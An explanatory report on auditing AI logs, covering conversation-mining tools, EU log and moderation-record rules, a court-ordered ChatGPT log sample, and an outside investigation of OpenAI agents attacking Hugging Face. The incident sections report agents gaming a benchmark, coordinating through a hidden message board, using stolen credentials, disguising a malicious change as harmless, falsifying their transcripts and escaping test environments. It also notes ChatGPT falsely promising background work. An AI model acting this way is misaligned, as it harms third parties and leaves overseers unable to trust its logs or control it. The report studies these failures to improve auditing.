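Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes another way to find unknown problems in ChatGPT conversations. A model looks for conversations where the user becomes frustrated or upset, then tries to determine whether ChatGPT caused this. Another step groups the problems by theme. The conversations found this way were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

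Later messages can reveal violations that weren't visible at first. One user made an ambiguous request for a program to delete selected data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The problem became clear only when the user complained that all their data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT wrote that it would work in the background and gave delivery times, then wrote hours later that it couldn't do the work.

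Doubling the share of violations is a modest gain. If 1 in 100,000 conversations contains a violation, an auditor who reads only conversations with upset users would still have to read about 50,000 to find one. The filter would also miss many violations of constraint D. A customer who hears that she can return a product after 60 days is probably pleased, and gets upset only when the retailer refuses the return. To catch the violation, the retailer has to connect her complaint with the earlier promise, which may be in a different run.

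Detection also depends on which model reads the conversations. In Sheahan's tests, GPT-5 detected problems better than the older o3, which did better than o1. The test set contained a higher share of problematic conversations than real traffic, so these results don't show what share of flags would be correct in live use.

### Anthropic's Clio

Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 to study how people use its model Claude without having employees read individual conversations. Claude summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a name and description for each group. Employees see only these descriptions. In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

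To protect privacy, Clio removes groups with too few conversations or users, so it is unsuitable for finding rare violations. If the refund agent made 100 forbidden promises of different kinds, a system like Clio could discard them all or put them in large groups of ordinary refund conversations. It would be better at finding a mistake that the agent makes in thousands of conversations.

Anthropic has also used Clio to look for coordinated misuse, such as networks of accounts that produced spam for search engines. Each conversation could look harmless by itself, so the pattern was visible only across conversations from many accounts.

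### Moderation records under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act has created a public record of decisions that outsiders can check. It requires online platforms, except the smallest, to explain each removal or restriction of a user's content in a "statement of reasons" and send a copy to a public database. The platform must also say in the statement whether it used automation. Platforms publish totals in separate transparency reports, so researchers can compare those totals with the database.

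*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), one of the first studies of this kind, covered 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Counting them all takes about six minutes at a million records per second. The study found widespread inconsistencies, most of all at X (formerly Twitter), and cast doubt on how reliable a database of self-reported decisions can be.

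Platforms were particularly inconsistent about automation. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) summarizes several studies in which platforms' reports contradicted their database entries. X reported some automated moderation but entered no automated decisions in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but entered no fully automated decisions.

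Some of these differences persisted. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared the database with the platforms' transparency reports, looking at decisions that platforms made on their own initiative to enforce their terms of service. The totals in the two sources should in principle be the same. The share of automated decisions differed relatively little between the sources for Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat, but Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn reported far more automation in their transparency reports than in their database entries.

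The study measured the differences with Cohen's h, which for two shares p and q is

h = 2 arcsin √p − 2 arcsin √q

With hundreds of millions of records, even a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point can be statistically significant, so it is more useful to measure the size of the difference, here with Cohen's h. If a platform reports 90% automation in one place and 89% in the other, h is 0.03. If it reports 90% and 60%, h is 0.73. Researchers usually call values around 0.2 small and values around 0.8 large.

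Comparing totals takes very little work and doesn't require access to the original posts. But when two totals differ, the comparison can't show which is wrong, and matching totals can both be wrong if they come from the same faulty system.

The platforms also choose how to classify their decisions. In the 2026 study, most of them recorded no own-initiative decisions based explicitly on illegal content. They could still have removed illegal content on their own initiative and classified the removals as violations of their terms of service. An auditor who searched the database for illegal content would then miss those removals. Similarly, if the refund agent recorded some refunds as "goodwill credits", a check that looked only for refunds would miss them.

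### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. Three articles matter most to an auditor:

- Article 12 requires that these systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime.
- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
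- Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to do the same with the logs they control.

Other laws can require longer retention periods, and authorities can ask providers for access to the logs. Under the EU's 2026 Omnibus amendments, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

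A refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the retailer would have no such duty under these articles. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 mostly describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of face recognition. A log could therefore meet the general requirement without recording everything an auditor needs to check a rule like constraint A. The international standards organizations ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logs, ISO/IEC 24970, which could make the requirements more concrete.

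Six months of logs are enough to check constraint A, which concerns only one run. They aren't enough for constraint B if the agent can refund an invoice in January and again in September. The retailer can fix this by keeping a list of refunded invoice numbers after it deletes the conversations. For constraint C, it could keep each claim's attributes and the decision. For constraint D, it has to read the conversations before deleting them.

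American rules on automated decisions mostly concern hiring. California's civil rights regulations require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. New York City requires an independent bias audit every year for certain automated hiring tools. The auditor, usually working from records of past applicants, compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race, and each combination of the two. This can reveal unequal treatment of a combined group, but only for combinations of sex and race. Neither rule requires anyone to check an AI agent's records against the company's own policies.

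### A court-ordered sample of 20 million conversations

Courts can give outsiders access to far more detailed records. The New York Times and other news organizations wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence in their copyright litigation against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, they planned to have experts analyse how ChatGPT used news articles and how often it falsely attributed statements to the newspapers.

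In the first dispute, The Times asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its conversation logs. OpenAI objected that this was out of proportion to the needs of the case and conflicted with its data retention rules. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the logs.

The parties next disputed how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The plaintiffs asked for 120 million, OpenAI offered 20 million, and they settled on 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports.

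Stein found that Wang had properly weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists three privacy protections she relied on: the sample's limit of 20 million logs, the removal of identifying information, and an existing court order that restricts how the parties may use confidential material.

Statistical precision alone wouldn't have required such a large sample. Suppose ChatGPT reproduces a news article in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 such conversations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%. With 120 million, six times as many, the plaintiffs could estimate it to within about 6%.

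A larger sample matters more if the plaintiffs want to find copies of particular articles. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in only one conversation in 100 million, a sample of 20 million conversations would have about an 18% chance of containing a copy, and a sample of 120 million would have a 70% chance.

Reading the conversations would be relatively cheap. A language model could read 20 million conversations of 1,000 tokens each for about $20,000, at $1 per million tokens. Removing personal information is harder, because users often mention names, illnesses or employers mid-sentence. A program has to find these details in every conversation, including the vast majority that have nothing to do with the case.

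OpenAI's proposed search would have revealed fewer irrelevant conversations, but the plaintiffs couldn't have checked how many relevant ones it missed, such as those where ChatGPT paraphrased an article without naming the newspaper. In other audits, the system's operator could hand over all the matches and a random sample of the rest. The auditor could then estimate how many relevant conversations the search missed while seeing far fewer private ones.

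In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Later logs would probably contain fewer copies, so an auditor who mixed the two periods could underestimate how often ChatGPT copied text before the filter.

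## Incident investigations from AI agent logs

The audits described so far mostly look for violations that nobody has reported. After an incident, investigators start from a known violation and use the log to work out what happened, why, and how much else went wrong. The most detailed public example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' logs. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

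### How the attack came to light

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. For an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified weakness can't be used to break in. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

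There were earlier warning signs besides the monitoring alert of 27 June. On 4 July, agents used the package store so heavily that it failed, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a new store, which erased the messages on the board agents were then using. It then restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

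An outsider, Hugging Face, found the violation. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it detected the intrusion itself and analysed it largely with AI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible.

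Reading a small random sample of runs would probably have revealed the message board much sooner. If OpenAI launched 50,000 agents, then 2.4% of them used the board, and a sample of 125 runs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of theirs. At 5 million tokens per run, reading the sample would cost about $625 at $1 per million tokens. The agents' reaction would have been hard to miss, since one wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The sample would have had to be larger at first, because only 76 agents had posted six hours after the first message. But the first successful intrusion into Hugging Face's servers came more than two days after that message.

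An exact check would have taken even fewer resources. OpenAI later identified most of the runs with a text search for the board's address. However, nobody could have written that search before knowing that agents could use a package store to send messages.

### Material and method

The investigators' two main sources were about 1,300 transcripts, which are logs of single runs that include the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board. The copy had 1.2 million entries, which made up just over 70,000 messages and files because agents had split their files into hundreds or thousands of entries each.

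Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was 5 million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to read them all. At OpenAI's maximum rate of 400 million tokens a minute, language models could read them once in about 16 minutes.

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. A full review of the retailer's log would cost about 5 cents per run. An investigation can afford to spend thousands of times as much per run because it usually covers far fewer runs.

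GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It read all the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deleting messages or considering whether to warn a human. It listed the relevant events, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model, which the investigators call "analysis agents", then read the highest-rated events and a random sample of the rest, looked up the context and wrote reports.

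The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages for the investigators to read. These were often hard to understand and didn't always mention the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis. They checked passages by hand where they could, but had to trust the analysis agents for much of the rest.

### Finding the missing runs

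OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later. It had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems. To find out how much this selection had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board on their second visit and looked for the agent run that produced each one.

Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack. The investigators found the writers of three, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found the writers of six. Six out of 15 is compatible with a true share from 16% to 68%, but even this small sample showed that the transcripts were missing a lot. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

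For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym run that mentioned the message board's address, which produced 1,196 transcripts. The investigators drew another 100 messages. They found the exact event in which an agent wrote the message for 93 of them and identified the likely writer of six more, which left one message unexplained. (Their detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so they may have counted one message twice.)

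One failure in 100 gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 4.7% on the failure rate. This fits the investigators' conclusion that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of the activity, because some end too early and others lost events when an agent's computing environment restarted.

This test works because the message board is a separate record of the same events. Like the retailer's comparison with the payment company's list of refunds, it can only reveal missing runs that left a trace in the second record. An agent that joined the attack but never wrote to this board would not show up. Some agents did communicate elsewhere, though the investigators think those messages were a small minority of the relevant ones.

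The fuller dataset changed the findings considerably. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Once they could match most messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could follow projects that involved hundreds of agents over several days. Cotra told The Indian Express that their view of the incident had "changed in big ways" during the six days (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). Their initial search for signs of a known violation, though a natural way to begin, probably turned up more about the attack than about the days of preparation that led to it.

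### Classifications and small samples

Some of the findings rest on small samples. For example, one agent acted as a coordinator and assigned work to others, who often passed parts of it on. In nine of 30 randomly sampled runs, the agent had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The 95% interval for the share of all agents is about 15% to 49%, or 180 to 590 of the 1,200 agents on the board. The sample therefore supports the claim that the coordinator influenced many agents, but it is too small to give a precise number.

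Other numbers depend on how the investigators defined a behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol found that at least 20% of agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tricking the benchmark's scoring program. The investigators think 20% is too low because the model interpreted the question narrowly.

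The search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real examples. None of these agents went on to warn anyone. False positives did little harm because people could read all ten results. The investigators have no comparable measurement of how many examples the search missed.

Sorting the messages was also difficult. An analysis agent defined 56 categories of work, and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned each message to one. The investigators found that the smaller model often confused attempts to alter transcripts with attempts to trick the scoring program directly, so they merged the two categories in their charts. The database for this step contained about 110,000 messages, far more than were actually posted, probably because it included failed attempts to post.

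The investigators used text patterns for simpler categories, such as questions and results. Most of these patterns came from analysis agents, and the investigators didn't have time to inspect each one. They expect that most of the 351 entries in one category are false positives.

They also had to estimate when events happened, because the transcripts had no timestamps for individual events. They looked for places where the time appeared in a transcript, for example because an agent had run a command that prints the date, and assumed that the events in between were evenly spaced. To test this method, they hid one known time and estimated it from the others. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

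These tests make the method look more accurate than it is, because the known times tend to be close together. The estimates are good enough for charts of activity per hour, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents did something first.

### Errors by the AI readers

The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

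The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as harmless. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the attack.

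The second review made the first one's error worse. Wijk told the Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous". The two reviews may have failed in the same way because they used the same model.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. About 5% of the agents were copies of it, and the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. The investigators found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer might have been less sympathetic to the agents, though no one tested this on these transcripts.

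Better prompts reduced some of the problems. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no one could have read this much material by hand in the time available. In an ordinary audit, a model's summary of a run is therefore weaker evidence than the events it cites, and someone should read those events before accusing or clearing an agent.

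### Falsified transcripts

The agents had falsified parts of 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. This is probably an underestimate, because the search that found them missed at least one case the investigators already knew about. An earlier, more general search for deception had found none of the falsification.

Every example the investigators found was a small test and easy to recognize. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, although a successful attempt might leave nothing to find. They argue that going from these tests to hidden falsification is a large step, and that they would expect to see some intermediate cases if agents had managed it. This argument is reasonable for the week they studied, but it supports few conclusions about later events, because OpenAI reports that the agents gained access to more of its systems after 13 July.

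Falsified entries are a problem for every check in this report that relies on the log. A program can evaluate constraint A correctly and still pass a run in which the agent paid $740 without approval, if the log shows a different amount. Reading more runs doesn't help, and neither does tamper-evident storage if the entry was false when it was written.

Here too, the retailer needs the payment company's records or another source that the agent can't influence. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

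The agents' goals also affected what the investigators could see. The agents aimed to fool the automatic scoring program, which they expected to read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people, and only weakly when they did. They often discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning and showed no interest in altering it. An investigator can't count on this openness from an agent that expects people to read its reasoning.

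Agents could have altered the message board too. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights to the system that stored it. In the transcripts the investigators had, agents tried to delete messages, but no attempt succeeded. The investigators think major changes are unlikely but can't rule them out. OpenAI could have avoided some of this uncertainty by copying the board as soon as Hugging Face reported the intrusion.

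### What other records added

Hugging Face instead worked from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, a separate computing environment that the agents had used during the attack. The company's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

These logs contained the agents' actions but not the discussions behind them. Hugging Face concluded that the agents attacked it to steal the benchmark's solutions. However, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. The transcripts and the board suggest that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could submit those answers without appearing to cheat.

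The agents' reasoning in the transcripts also shows that many recognized the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Their reasoning contradicts Fortune's (2026) early interpretation, published in July, that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

The two sets of records agree on some points. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time. This agreement is stronger evidence than a second reading of the same log, because two separate records would have to contain matching errors for it to be wrong.

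OpenAI's own report covers a longer period in less detail. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour that led to the attack emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. An investigator with only the transcripts from July could not have established this. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Zvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found far more new information in the outside investigation than in OpenAI's report, which mostly confirmed what was already known.

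The two reports are not independent checks of each other. OpenAI gave the outside investigators the logs they studied, and it used their work in its own analysis. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to confirm its claims.

The companies also revised their public accounts as they learned more. OpenAI, for example, later reported that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such revisions don't mean the reporting failed, as long as the companies date their corrections and don't change claims silently. Likewise, when auditors report that they found no evidence of something, they should date the statement and list the logs they had searched by then.

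### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigators could cover. The period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from its last week. The investigators could describe the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation, but could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate.

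They also had less access than METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation. The table compares METR's general recommendations, as The Decoder reported them in July, with the access they had.

| METR's recommendation | Access in this investigation |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents |
| Read complete transcripts | Nearly complete for the message board's users from 7 to 13 July |
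| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators had to paraphrase other passages. Readers outside OpenAI therefore can't check most of the findings against the logs.

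Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure probably matters more for judging how severe the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, pointed out that the nuclear and aviation industries also have trade secrets but still give outsiders access to their systems.

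The investigators acknowledge a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the three knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this influenced some of the wording and redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment apart from the free credit, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

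They also emphasize that OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they asked for it. The extra access mattered because they found the most serious gaps in the first dataset only through their own tests. An auditor who has to accept a fixed set of logs should at least ask for a second record that can show what is missing from them.

According to METR, one of its employees and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. Their work examined how well the safeguards work, which the July investigation had not covered.

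### Other incidents

In a May 2026 report, METR had already collected 44 incidents in which agents from several major developers acted against their users' intentions. These included fabricated results, escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what the agents had done. METR now wants companies to record such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A list of known incidents is useful for deciding what to search for, but it can't show how often the companies' checks miss something.

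Anthropic and Meta have also reported smaller incidents, according to the Indian Express. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's incidents, agents escaped from isolated test environments to cheat on tasks.

Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards too. OpenAI's text search found almost all the users of one board because every relevant run contained the same address. It would miss agents that communicate elsewhere. To find those agents, an auditor could look for any place where one run writes something that another run later reads, although many shared files and databases will be used this way legitimately.
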